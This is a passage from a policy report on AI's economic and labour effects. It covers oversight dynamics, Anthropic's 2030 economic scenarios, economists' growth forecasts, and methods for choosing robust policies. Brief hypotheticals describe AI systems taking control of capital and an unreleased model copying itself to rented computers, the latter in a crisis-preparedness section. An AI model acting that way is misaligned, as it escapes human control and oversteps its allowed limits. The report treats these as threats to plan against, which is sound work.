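Here a measures how readily people notice harm, blame AI for it and organise, while b measures how far dependence on AI holds the government back. More powerful AI can increase both harm and dependence, so it could strengthen or weaken oversight. For example, if harm is 10 and dependence is 6, oversight rises by 3.2 when a is 0.5 and b is 0.3, but falls by 1 when a is 0.2 and b is 0.5. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something closer to the first case, and Kulveit and colleagues something closer to the second. Nobody has measured a or b, but different expectations about their values would explain how both sides can accept the same forecast of AI's abilities and still disagree.

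Imagine that in 2029 a country's banks and insurers replace 80,000 office staff with AI agents from two foreign suppliers.

In one version, the companies announce the job cuts in the same month, seven months before an election, in cities where a finance union is strong. Newspapers blame AI, and both main parties promise to act. The finance ministry supports the parties because it still relies on income tax. The new government makes any firm that replaces staff with AI pay those staff for another year, so the next bank that wants to automate has to budget for this. The suppliers complain but stay because the country is too large a market to abandon.

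In the other version, the same 80,000 jobs disappear as temporary contracts end and companies leave vacancies unfilled. Managers blame high interest rates. The people affected are scattered and few belong to a union. As income-tax revenue falls, the government cuts some labour inspectors' posts and moves other inspectors to processing benefit claims. One supplier offers to build a data centre if ministers drop a plan to audit its systems, and they agree because they badly need the investment. The government then has fewer rules and fewer inspectors when the next round of job losses begins.

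Both versions have the same technology and the same number of lost jobs. They differ in whether people can see what happened, whether they can organise, where the government gets its money and how easily the suppliers could leave. Jedlička points out that the public's view of who caused a layoff can have more political effect than the real cause. A strong reaction does not guarantee good policy, since the first government might have banned AI agents from banking altogether and had to reverse the ban a year later.

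### Evidence that would separate the two

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes two useful tests. One is whether audits and incident reports reliably reduce harm or harm grows faster than oversight. The other is whether labour markets, schools and law adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. Kulveit and colleagues would also track how much income goes to AI rather than to people, and how far governments rely on AI. None of these measures directly shows whether oversight responds to pressure, so observers would need to watch governments as well as AI.

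| What to watch | If oversight responds | If oversight weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Time between a documented harm and a binding rule | Shorter with each shock | Longer, or no rule follows |
| Laws passed after large job losses | New duties on employers, or income for those replaced | Exemptions for firms that use AI |
| Enforcement | Inspections keep pace with the use of AI | Inspections fall behind |
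| Public finances | New taxes replace lost revenue from wages | Governments accept the loss and cut services |
| Threats by suppliers to leave | Governments keep their rules and suppliers stay | Governments withdraw their rules |
| Officials who supervise AI | Can overrule it, and sometimes do | Approve almost everything |

Comparing countries could easily mislead. If AI companies prefer places with few rules, the countries that use the most AI will have the weakest oversight, even if AI did nothing to weaken it. Researchers would learn more by following one country over time, or by comparing countries that entered the same shock with similar rules but different levels of dependence on AI.

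The claim that adoption will be slow can also be tested. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Narayanan would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. AI agents that often finish a day's software work come close to this in one field. If they did the same across ordinary office work, it would be much harder to argue that law will keep up because adoption is slow.

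The evidence on oversight is mixed so far. The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models shows that a state can act quickly against a powerful AI company, but the reasons had nothing to do with jobs. The EU's postponement of its duties on employers could equally be a delay or a lasting retreat. If the duties begin on the new date and national authorities enforce them, it was a delay. A second postponement, when far more employers use AI, would be better evidence that dependence on AI is weakening oversight.

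## Putting numbers on the scenarios with economic models

Transformation Economy and Paper Prosperity differ on whether the economy would grow strongly while people lose work. Both are stories, so readers cannot check the calculation behind them. An economic model starts with explicit numbers for how capable AI is and how firms use it, then uses equations to calculate growth, wages and unemployment.

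The AI company Anthropic published such a model of the US economy in September 2026. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use it in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* to compare modest, substantial and extreme change by 2030, without attaching probabilities to the three scenarios. Anthropic sells the technology the model describes, so it helps that the company published all the settings and an online tool for changing the main ones.

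### How the model works

The model treats a job as a bundle of tasks. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* uses nursing as an example. AI cannot bathe a patient, but it can help the nurse draft discharge instructions and may take over ordering supplies. It can also create new work, such as checking how well an AI system prioritises incoming patients. Different people can do the same task in different ways, so AI might handle some of a country's contract reviews while lawyers do the rest unaided.

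Five numbers describe AI in the model:

- Reach (m) is the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect. Each task counts in proportion to the wages that employers paid for it before AI.
- Use (d) is how often people or firms actually use AI when they do those tasks.
- Gain (a) is how much more productive AI makes the work each time. The model states it as a natural logarithm, so a gain of 0.45 means 57 per cent more output for the same cost.
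- The automation share is the part of this work that AI does alone. In the rest, it assists a worker.
- New tasks are the tasks for people that appear for each task AI automates.

In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations, which cover management, professional, sales and office work and employ 62 per cent of American workers. When AI takes over some of their tasks, employers need fewer people at the current wage. Pay adjusts slowly, closing about half the gap to its new level in a year, so firms lay off some staff. They can look for work in other occupations, such as construction or cooking, but a software engineer cannot quickly become an electrician. In normal times, a job search outside someone's own occupational group is only 17 per cent as effective in the model as one inside it.

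The table shows the settings for the start of 2030.

| Setting | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach (m) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Use (d) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Tasks done with AI (m × d) | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Gain (a) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Extra output for the same cost | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Automation share | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Tasks automated | 2% | 9% | 27% |
| New tasks for each one automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
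| Effectiveness of job search in the other group | 17% | 8% | 4% |

In an economy with 100 equally paid tasks, AI can affect 30 under the substantial scenario. People use it 40 per cent of the time, which amounts to 12 tasks. AI does nine of those alone and helps with three. The nine automated tasks lead to about two new ones, so people end up with roughly seven fewer tasks.

All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, a reach of 14 per cent and use of 10 per cent, which together imply that AI was involved in 1.4 per cent of tasks. The estimate of reach comes from records of how people used Anthropic's model, Claude, in late 2025. Korinek and colleagues consider it conservative because it leaves out tasks for which people rarely used Claude.

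### What the model gives for 2030

| Result at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP above the no-AI path | 0 | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages against the no-AI path | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages against the no-AI path | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
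| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The scenarios stay close together until the end of 2027, which matters for deciding when to act.

A short formula gives most of the gain in productivity:

productivity gain ≈ 0.6 × m × d × a

The formula multiplies by 0.6, labour's share of income before AI, because m measures tasks as a share of wages, not of the whole economy. In the substantial scenario, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 per cent. In the extreme scenario, it gives about 14 per cent, compared with 13.4 per cent from the full model.

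GDP rises by more than productivity because AI also makes it worthwhile to build more data centres and other capital. In the modest scenario, higher productivity adds 0.7 per cent to GDP. The capital stock is 2.3 per cent larger, and capital earns 40 per cent of income, so the extra capital adds about another 0.9 per cent, for a total of 1.6 per cent.

Wages outside cognitive work rise because tasks in the model are complements, meaning that the economy needs them in combination. If AI helps architects produce twice as many designs, demand for builders rises. Few architects can retrain quickly as builders, so builders' pay goes up.

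Suppose the economy would have produced 100 without AI, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners of capital. In the extreme scenario it produces 132.4. Workers still receive about 60 in total, which is now 45.2 per cent of output. Owners receive about 72.6, or 81 per cent more than without AI.

Workers in different occupations fare very differently, however. Cognitive workers' total pay falls by 31 per cent, because there are over a fifth fewer jobs and each pays less. Other workers gain nearly the same amount. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 per cent of GDP would restore cognitive workers' income, and the economy's gain is almost three times their loss. But nothing in the model would bring about such a transfer.

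Statisticians measure the labour share in several ways, so the fall in the share matters more than its final level. The model starts from a conventional 60 per cent, but in September 2026 Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* put workers' share at a record low of 53 per cent in the second quarter.

### How much depends on capital and wages

How quickly investors can add capital has a large effect on wages, and economists disagree about the speed. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in the return on capital, which puts the average wage in the extreme scenario 9.7 per cent above the no-AI path. If the capital stock grew by only 1 per cent for the same rise, the average wage would be 9.2 per cent below that path. If investors supplied as much capital as firms wanted at an unchanged return, it would be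 30.1 per cent above.

This seems to conflict with the UK's Augmented Growth scenario, where scarce computing capacity protects jobs by limiting how widely firms use AI. The model fixes the use of AI in advance, so scarce capital cannot slow automation. Scarcity only makes capital more expensive, and its owners take income that would otherwise go to wages. An official who expects a shortage of data centres should therefore lower d as well as the supply of capital.

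Whether cognitive workers mainly lose pay or jobs depends on how quickly their wages adjust. In the extreme scenario, if wages adjusted immediately, they would fall 42 per cent below the no-AI path, but unemployment among cognitive workers would be only 2.6 per cent. If wages adjusted very slowly, they would end slightly above that path, but unemployment would reach 24 per cent. At least in this model, a law that only protected pay would therefore increase unemployment.

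Mediocre AI can be harder to deal with than excellent AI. Korinek and colleagues also tested a mixed case in which AI has the reach, use and gain of the substantial scenario, but displaces workers as heavily as in the extreme one while capital is slow to adjust. GDP rises by 7.2 per cent, and total labour income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 per cent of what GDP would be without AI. Compensating cognitive workers would use 84 per cent of the gain, leaving the government very little to win anyone else's support.

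### What Americans' expectations imply

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. They also asked how widely people would use AI, how much time it would save, how much it would do alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation.

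The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40 per cent of what it could do. Respondents did not forecast GDP or unemployment themselves; the model calculated both from each person's answers. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 per cent above the no-AI path and unemployment of 4.6 per cent. The middle half of the GDP results ranged from 3 to 19 per cent above that path. These results include only the 3,259 people who answered all five questions for 2030.

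Estimates of AI capability depend heavily on how the question is worded. Cognitive workers' answers about the eight tasks imply that AI will be able to do 71 per cent of cognitive work by 2030. When asked about their own working hours, the median cognitive worker said 27 per cent. Because cognitive work makes up 62 per cent of the total, the lower answer gives a reach of about 17 per cent, below the modest scenario's. People may underestimate how replaceable they are, or they may know of parts of their jobs that the eight tasks miss.

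### Where governance would enter the model

The model contains no policy, but governments could influence several of its settings:

- Licensing, liability and sector rules affect how widely firms use AI.
- Public purchasing and research funding could favour AI that assists workers, and so lower the automation share.
- Training and easier entry to licensed trades could make it easier to search for work in a new occupation.

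The model stops at income before tax, so taxes and benefits have to be added afterwards. Competition policy has no obvious place in it, because it assumes competitive markets in which users pay no more for AI than it costs to provide. It therefore cannot represent the few dominant suppliers in the Big AI scenario. It also does not distinguish between owners of capital who live at home and those who live abroad.

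A simple calculation shows how much governance could matter even if AI were as capable as in the extreme scenario. It is an illustration, not a result from the model. Keep the reach at 50 per cent and suppose that policy lowers use from 60 to 40 per cent and the automation share from 90 to 50 per cent:

- Before: 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 27 per cent of tasks automated
- After: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10 per cent of tasks automated

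Under the short formula, a drop of nearly two thirds in automation would reduce the productivity gain by only a third, from about 14 to about 10 per cent.

This looks favorable partly because the formula does not contain the automation share. AI that assists a worker raises productivity by as much as AI that replaces one, so switching from one to the other doesn't reduce the gain. But in the model, technology determines which kind of AI suits a task, so a government can't turn an automated system into a tool that assists people by passing a law, though it can fund such tools.

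Suppose instead that the government bans automation for some tasks, and people go back to doing them without AI. Automated tasks again fall from 27 to 10 per cent, and AI still assists with the same 3 per cent. AI is then involved in 13 per cent of tasks, and the productivity gain is only about 6 per cent. Both policies leave the same number of tasks automated, but the ban loses more than half of the productivity gain.

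### Why economists expect much less growth

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) reported far lower numbers in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with unusually accurate track records and 401 members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey from October 2025 to February 2026 with economists from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities.

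Participants considered slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or outperform any freelance software engineer and run a company as well as a highly competent chief executive, and robots can do household and factory work without guidance. Economists gave this scenario an average probability of 14 per cent. Their median growth forecast for it was 3.3 per cent a year, compared with 15.4 per cent in the extreme scenario.

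Much of this gap comes from differences in what the two figures describe.

| | Extreme scenario | Rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|
| What it specifies | What AI can do, how widely firms use it and how much it automates | What AI can do |
| Date of that AI | Start of 2030 | End of 2030 |
| Growth figure | The twelve months to January 2030 | Yearly average from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030 |
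| Capable robots | Left out | Included |
| Recessions, trade wars and other shocks | Left out | Forecasters could allow for them |

Averaging makes the biggest difference. Growth in the extreme scenario speeds up towards the end, so it averages about 8 per cent a year from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030. The economists' five-year period also ends nearly a year before the date given for the AI they were asked to imagine, so it could miss the fastest growth.

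That still leaves a gap of almost five percentage points. Growth of 3.3 per cent a year for five years would make the economy about 6 per cent larger than growth of 2 per cent. The economists therefore expected a slightly smaller effect than in the model's substantial scenario, even though the AI they were considering was more capable than in its extreme scenario.

The main reason is adoption. Survey participants were told that regulation, social norms and slow integration could all keep firms from using AI's abilities. In the rapid scenario, economists expected generative AI to assist with about 24 per cent of working hours in 2030. That figure is not directly comparable with the 30 per cent of tasks in the extreme scenario, where AI does nine tenths of the work alone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, reports that economists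 often pointed to the slow gains from electricity and personal computers. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and the time needed to build power plants and data centres.

Some real disagreement remains. The economists' typical 10th-to-90th percentile range for growth in the rapid scenario was 1.2 to 5.5 per cent, and an average of 8 per cent is well above that. An economist could accept every equation in Anthropic's model and still think it extremely unlikely that by 2030 firms would use AI for 60 per cent of what it can do.

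In a survey by Karger and colleagues, economists disagreed more about AI's effect on growth than about how far AI would progress. Disagreement over what a given level of AI would do to growth explained 16 per cent of the total variation in forecasts of growth to 2030, while disagreement over AI progress explained 0.3 per cent. Most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. Tom Cunningham, who summarised the Windfall Trust's scenarios, had argued that economists disagree mainly about AI. The survey may understate that disagreement, because two economists who both considered "rapid" progress may have imagined different AI, and their disagreement about technology would then look like disagreement about economics.

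The survey also has limits as a guide to December 2026. In its slow scenario, AI at the end of 2030 can do about half of freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. The best AI had already passed eight hours in METR's tests by February 2026. The 39 per cent probability that the economists gave slow progress therefore looks high, although that scenario also covers research, writing and robots. A related panel surveyed in February gave rapid progress a higher probability but made similar economic forecasts. Participants saw charts of past growth while answering, which Karger and colleagues accept may have kept their forecasts close to historical rates.

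Forecasters who expected the most growth emphasised scientific breakthroughs, whereas in the extreme scenario of Anthropic's model, nearly all the growth comes from automating existing office work and adding capital. AI raises the economy's stock of ideas by only 0.6 per cent by 2030 in that scenario. In the model, AI helps research mainly by enlarging the economy, which increases the research budget, and new ideas take years to add up. More than one economist who reviewed the model thought this might underestimate how far AI could speed up technological progress.

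### When AI itself captures the gains

Both studies assume that people own the capital that earns the extra income. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, consider what would happen if people did not own that capital. They use a general framework, without dates or numerical forecasts, in which output depends on physical capital and on cognitive work that either people or AI can supply. They define transformative AI more strictly than most writers do, as AI that could do every economically valuable task better than people.

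Their five scenarios all leave out policy.

| Scenario | What AI does | Who eventually receives the income |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a tool | Helps people but cannot replace them | Workers and owners of capital, much as before AI |
| Partial automation | Does some essential tasks alone | The same groups, perhaps after a long rise in inequality |
| Transformative AI | Can do all essential tasks | Owners of physical capital, such as chips and robots |
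| Dual economy | Also controls its own earnings and buys capital | Increasingly AI itself |
| AI economy | Takes control of all capital | Whoever AI chooses, possibly no people at all |

In the first two scenarios, human work remains the bottleneck, so people can still charge for it. Once AI can do all essential work, the hardware it runs on becomes the bottleneck, and the hardware's owners collect nearly all the income.

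The dual economy could begin with gradual disempowerment, as managers hand AI systems control of their companies' money, or with a law that allows AI systems to make agreements in their own right. The systems then use their earnings to buy more chips and robots. They respect people's property, but their part of the economy grows much faster, so the human part gradually becomes insignificant.

The figures for the extreme scenario show why national statistics could hide this. Out of a GDP of 132.4, workers received about 60 and owners of capital about 72.6. Suppose that, of the capital income, people kept only the 40 they would have earned without AI, and AI systems kept the other 32.6. GDP would still be 32 per cent higher, but people's total income would be the same as without AI. Inequality among people might even fall again, as Growiec and colleagues point out, because nobody would own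 the booming part of the economy any more.

They add that people in one country have the same incomes whether foreigners or AI systems take the gains. The profits that leave Britain in Transformation Economy affect British households just as they would if AI systems took them. The remedies would differ, though, since Britain can negotiate a tax treaty with the United States.

Growiec and colleagues and Korinek and colleagues also reach different conclusions about the long run, because they describe different kinds of AI. Korinek and colleagues expect wages to benefit once capital has adjusted, while Growiec and colleagues expect labour's share of income to fall towards zero under transformative AI. In Anthropic's model, AI never touches 38 per cent of the work that people do, so the economy always needs workers. How workers fare in the long run therefore depends heavily on whether any essential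 work remains that only people can do.

### What the models leave out

Anthropic's model assumes that firms can sell everything they produce, so it leaves out the weak demand that cancels most of the growth in Transformation Economy. In the model, workers who lose their jobs do not cause layoffs elsewhere by spending less. The 11.9 per cent unemployment in the extreme scenario could therefore be too low, and the growth rate too high. For the same reason, the model can't settle the disagreement between Transformation Economy and Paper Prosperity.

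The model also has no financial system. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56 per cent above the no-AI path by 2030, and that increase has to be financed. If investors lost confidence halfway through, construction would slow and lenders could fail, but the model cannot show this because it has no share prices, bank loans or recessions.

Leaving out better robots mainly makes the results look better for workers outside offices. Their wages rise by a third in the model because AI cannot do their jobs and few office workers can move into those jobs quickly. Capable robots would reduce that gain and close off the occupations where displaced office workers find jobs. This is largely why Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030.

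The model also understates the cost of changing occupation. In the model, an accountant who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage despite being inexperienced. Some reviewers doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all, and some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understated what they could already see in the data.

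The model also omits politics, from opposition to data centres to emergency support for the unemployed. An early backlash would reduce the use of AI and the growth that comes with it. Emergency income support could greatly improve the lives of people replaced by automation without changing how much is automated, but this improvement would not appear in the model's figures for wages and the labour share.

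## Choosing policies that hold up across scenarios

Economic models can estimate what a scenario would do to wages and growth, but a government must choose a policy without knowing which scenario will happen. In public debate, people often settle on a forecast and then argue for the policy that suits it. *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (Cheng and Schaal, 2026) describes two camps that often dismiss each other's predictions as unserious. One expects AI to reallocate labour gradually, as earlier technologies did, and the other expects it to hollow out the working class within a decade. They disagree about whether workers need retraining or a universal basic income largely because their forecasts differ.

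Planners can avoid some of this dispute by scoring each policy in every scenario. Sometimes one policy does well enough in all of them for both camps to accept it, even if it is neither camp's first choice.

### Four kinds of policy

- A robust policy does acceptably well in every scenario considered, even if it is best in none.
- A no-regret policy is worth having in every scenario, including one where AI changes very little. Better statistics on hiring are a good candidate because they are cheap and useful in any economy.
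- A hedging policy costs something in most scenarios but limits the damage in a bad one, as fire insurance does.
- A contingent policy is one that a government prepares now and starts only if a stated condition occurs.

One policy can fit several of these descriptions. A law that automatically raises unemployment benefits in a slump is contingent, and it is also a hedge if the government has to build up a fund beforehand. Advocates often call a policy "no-regret" when they mean only that it is cheap. Officials can test that label by checking whether the policy is worse than doing nothing in any scenario.

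### Three rules for choosing

Suppose that officials have given each policy a score in each scenario. They could then choose by any of three common rules:

- Expected value: weight each score by the scenario's probability, as in ordinary decision analysis, and choose the policy with the highest total.
- Maximin: find the lowest score of each policy and choose the policy whose lowest score is highest.
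- Minimax regret: regret is how much worse a policy does in a scenario than the best policy for that scenario. Find the largest regret of each policy and choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

Of expected value, maximin and minimax regret, only expected value requires probabilities for the scenarios. Maximin suits a government that could not cope with the worst outcome, and minimax regret suits one that expects voters to ask later why it did not do something better.

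In an invented example, a finance ministry is considering four options. It could wait, pay for retraining, set up an automatic income insurance that replaces part of people's lost earnings, or put strict limits on replacing staff with AI. It has three scenarios:

- Slow adoption: AI improves, but most firms use it cautiously.
- Governed boom: AI spreads quickly, competition keeps it cheap, and unions win workers a share of the gains.
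- Ungoverned boom: the same AI spreads just as quickly, but a few suppliers and owners take most of the gains and many people lose their jobs.

No scenario already includes any of the four policies. Each score, out of 100, combines people's incomes, how evenly those incomes are spread, and what the policy costs. The table gives regret in brackets.

| Policy | Slow adoption | Governed boom | Ungoverned boom | Lowest score | Largest regret |
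|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 80 (0) | 85 (1) | 10 (65) | 10 | 65 |
| Retraining | 78 (2) | 86 (0) | 30 (45) | 30 | 45 |
| Income insurance | 72 (8) | 80 (6) | 65 (10) | 65 | 10 |
| Strict limits | 45 (35) | 55 (31) | 75 (0) | 45 | 35 |

Income insurance ranks first under both maximin and minimax regret, although it is not the best policy in any single scenario. It is a hedge, since it scores 8 points less than waiting if adoption is slow. None of the options is strictly no-regret. Even retraining does slightly worse than waiting if adoption is slow, because people spend time learning skills they turn out not to need.

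For expected value, let p be the probability of the ungoverned boom and suppose that the other two scenarios are equally likely. Insurance averages 76 across those two and retraining averages 82. Insurance therefore has the higher expected value when

76(1 − p) + 65p > 82(1 − p) + 30p

which is true when p is above 6/41, or about 15 per cent. The same calculation for strict limits, which average 50 in the other two scenarios, shows that insurance is better until p reaches about 72 per cent. The best policy on expected value is therefore:

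- waiting, if p is below about 2 per cent
- retraining, from about 2 to 15 per cent
- income insurance, from about 15 to 72 per cent
- strict limits, above about 72 per cent

Two advisers can therefore recommend the same policy even if one gives the ungoverned boom a 20 per cent chance and the other gives it 70 per cent. But an adviser who gives it a 5 per cent chance would still prefer retraining.

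### How different scores change the choice

The result depends heavily on the score of 65 for insurance in the ungoverned boom. That score assumes the scheme has enough money and pays out in time. If the scheme relied on payroll taxes, its income would fall just as claims rose. It might also miss many of the people affected, because trainees who can't find a job have no lost earnings to insure.

If the score is really 35, strict limits are best under maximin, with a lowest score of 45, and under minimax regret, with a largest regret of 35 against 40 for insurance. Retraining has the highest expected value until p reaches about 42 per cent, and strict limits have the highest above that, so insurance no longer has the highest expected value at any probability.

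The table shows this change and two others. Its last column treats all three scenarios as equally likely.

| Change to the example | Maximin | Minimax regret | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Insurance | Insurance | Insurance |
| Insurance scores 35 in the ungoverned boom | Limits | Limits | Retraining |
| Limits do less harm, scoring 68 in slow adoption and 70 in the governed boom | Limits | Insurance | Insurance |
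| The ministry counts only total income in the ungoverned boom, and scores the four policies 70, 68, 62 and 30 | Wait | Wait | Wait |

The last change comes from values. The technology and its effects are the same as before, but the ministry no longer cares who receives the income. No decision rule can settle whether it should, and officials who publish only the winning policy would hide that disagreement.

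Maximin and minimax regret also have weaknesses. Under maximin, a ministry would choose insurance even if the ungoverned boom had only a one-in-a-million chance of happening. If the ministry added a catastrophe in which every policy scored zero, all four would tie and maximin couldn't help it choose between them.

The policy that minimax regret favours can depend on options nobody would choose. Suppose insurance scores 42 in the ungoverned boom. Its largest regret is 33, so it narrowly beats strict limits at 35. Somebody then proposes nationalising every AI company, which scores 5, 5 and 80. The ministry rejects this plan, which is hopeless in two of the scenarios, but including it in the comparison raises the best score in the ungoverned boom from 75 to 80. The largest regret for insurance rises to 38 while the figure for strict limits stays at 35, so the ministry would switch to strict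 limits.

A ministry could apply all three rules and look for the score that would change the answer. In this example, investigating whether the insurance scheme would work in a severe shock would be more useful than arguing about whether p is 30 or 40 per cent.

### Twenty options for Europe

The Centre for Future Generations used expert judgement instead of numerical payoffs to choose policies for *AI Preparedness*. Evaluators assessed more than forty policies for urgency, political tractability, difficulty and likely performance across five scenarios: AI progress levels off, a few firms dominate, the United States and China race, governments cooperate, or AI automates its own research. They also stated their confidence in each policy and voted for their ten favourites, after which the centre kept twenty policies.

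It rates six of the twenty as very urgent:

- unify the EU's capital markets
- hire AI experts into government at close to industry pay
- create zones where companies can get permits for data centres quickly
- use AI to defend critical infrastructure against cyberattacks
- fund research that makes AI models harder to misuse
- invest in basic AI safety science

Most of the list is about Europe's capacity to build AI, protect itself and influence other countries. Only one option, reforming national tax bases to depend less on employment, deals directly with job losses. The centre treats it as a long-term measure because it would take many years to carry out. But if job losses came as quickly as in Transformation Economy, the reform would need to start early.

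The method may favour general capacity over specific remedies. Almost any government would benefit from more money and expertise, so policies that provide them do well in every scenario. A plan to break up a dominant AI supplier might be essential if a few firms controlled the market, but it would score badly for robustness because it might be pointless in other scenarios.

CFG gives its reasons for each option, but its robustness statement for capital markets covers only how useful the option would be, from "critical" to "valuable". Regret also depends on what the money and political effort could have achieved elsewhere. CFG itself rates unifying capital markets as difficult and low in political tractability, so the effort could be considerable.

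The centre also warns governments against picking single items, because carrying out part of the package would not deliver part of the benefits. A joint European laboratory, for example, would need the new data centres to train its models. So even if each option is robust on its own, the package may not be. If each of five linked reforms had an 80 per cent chance of success and the chances were independent, all five would succeed only about a third of the time.

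### Google DeepMind's two evaluations

*Economic Policy for AGI*, by Google DeepMind economists Jacobs and Imas (2026), assesses eleven policies for managing disruption from advanced AI. The criteria include welfare and resilience, people's agency and democratic power, feasibility, and durability across scenarios. Judging these separately is useful because a policy can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a generous payment that a government could withdraw at will might protect people's living standards but give them little power. The essay appears on the site of the DeepMind Institute, whose articles are not Google's official view (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

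*Economic Policy for AGI*, a research paper from the company, covers 24 labour, welfare and tax policies under disruption ranging from mild shocks to a theoretical economy without human labour. The researchers used an automated multi-agent evaluation instead of a panel vote. They recommend a phased "least regret" strategy based on a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy.

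Under a negative income tax, people who earn little receive money from the tax authority instead of paying it. Suppose everyone is entitled to £12,000 a year and pays 40 per cent tax on all earnings. Somebody with no job receives £12,000. Somebody who earns £10,000 owes £4,000, so they receive £8,000 and have £18,000 in total. At £30,000 the tax and the entitlement cancel out, and people who earn more are net taxpayers.

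Such a policy would do well across many scenarios because payments rise when earnings fall, whether people lose their jobs or only some of their hours. It would therefore help underemployed workers, who are not counted as unemployed, and trainees whom nobody hires. Officials would not have to forecast the size of the shock or prove that AI caused it.

Automated evaluation lets researchers compare far more combinations of policies and scenarios than they could in a workshop. But agents that share a model or training data may make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts. A government could check the method by giving agents and economists the same sample of cases and examining where they disagree.

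### Preparing capabilities for a crisis

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) compare the capabilities governments need rather than complete policies. A capability combines an action with a target, such as containing a model that is already in use. If an unreleased model copied itself to rented computers, a government would need to know who would detect it, which agency would take charge and what legal powers could be used to stop it. Officials can work that out without knowing how likely the event is.

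Planners using this method first build a library of scenarios in four classes: concentration of power, loss of control over AI, biological threats and cyberattacks. They vary three yes-or-no factors within each class, which gives eight combinations. Next, they judge whether each capability applies in each scenario, whether the government could use it in time and whether anything could replace it. They also score its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. Finally, they apply a decision rule to these ratings.

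Under the no-regret rule, a capability counts in a scenario if it applies, is at least moderately effective and avoids the worst side effects. A stricter rule counts a capability only if it stops the crisis. The choice of rule can reverse a ranking. In a library of 32 scenarios, a coordination centre that is moderately effective in 24 but never stops the crisis would score 75 per cent under the no-regret rule and zero under the stricter one. A shutdown power that stops the crisis in eight scenarios and does nothing in the others would score 25 per cent under both.

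The pilot had a similar result. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under most of the rules. Under the strict rule, containing AI deployment ranked highest, meeting the standard in 32 per cent of scenarios, while mobilising institutions met it in only 4 per cent. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that, if the agreement among the other rules holds up, governments could begin with capabilities that rank highly under most of those rules before deciding how much risk to accept. The evidence for that agreement is thin, since the pilot covered 13 of 65 capabilities and at most two people rated each one.

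The researchers assign no probabilities, but counting scenarios gives every scenario in the library the same weight, which can mislead. They cite a list of capabilities that FEMA, the US emergency agency, once derived from 15 national scenarios. Twelve of those scenarios involved terrorism, so the list leaned towards terrorism too. A library of economic scenarios would have the same problem if most of them featured sudden mass unemployment and few featured falling working hours or rising prices for AI.

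Readers should also check how each author defines a named rule. The pilot's "minimax" rule, for example, selects capabilities that have no substitute, which differs from both maximin and minimax regret.

### What a mixed group could agree on

The July 2026 workshop of the Partnership on AI and the Windfall Trust tested proposals on people who would have to support them or live with them. About a third of the 46 participants came from industry. Small groups revised a starter list of proposals in response to the Slow and Fast scenarios, then voted on which looked most promising.

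American participants favoured extending existing programmes such as Medicare and Social Security towards universal services, because there might be no time to create new ones in the Fast scenario. In the global discussions, the more popular ideas included open-source models trained on local data, giving workers a say in how AI is developed and used, and public purchasing rules that require impact assessments and protect workers. Governments could start on purchasing rules early, since they already decide what they buy.

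The disagreements were mostly about money and timing. Participants agreed that governments should capture some of the wealth AI creates, but not on how. In the American discussions, some participants opposed government stakes in leading AI companies. Those in the global discussions were especially wary of loans, because many countries already have heavy debts. Some groups wanted support such as larger unemployment payments to start automatically, while others replied that governments have historically built such measures only after a crisis.

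The participants' worry that their proposals were too small for Fast also came up in RAND's crisis games, which ran from April 2025 to May 2026. Sytsma reports that players in nearly every game warned that AI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly and overwhelm existing safety nets. A vote on which proposals are most promising cannot establish that a policy is robust, because a proposal can rank first in both scenarios and still be far too small for one of them. Participants would also need to estimate how many people each proposal would help, and by how much.

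The Partnership on AI and the Windfall Trust planned to publish a fuller account of the scenarios in autumn 2026 and to develop the best-supported proposals in a separate report. Officials who want more options can start with the policy collection described in the Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas*. The collection covers problems from short-term job losses to a lasting decline in the importance of human labour.

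### Brakes, steers, buffers and shifts

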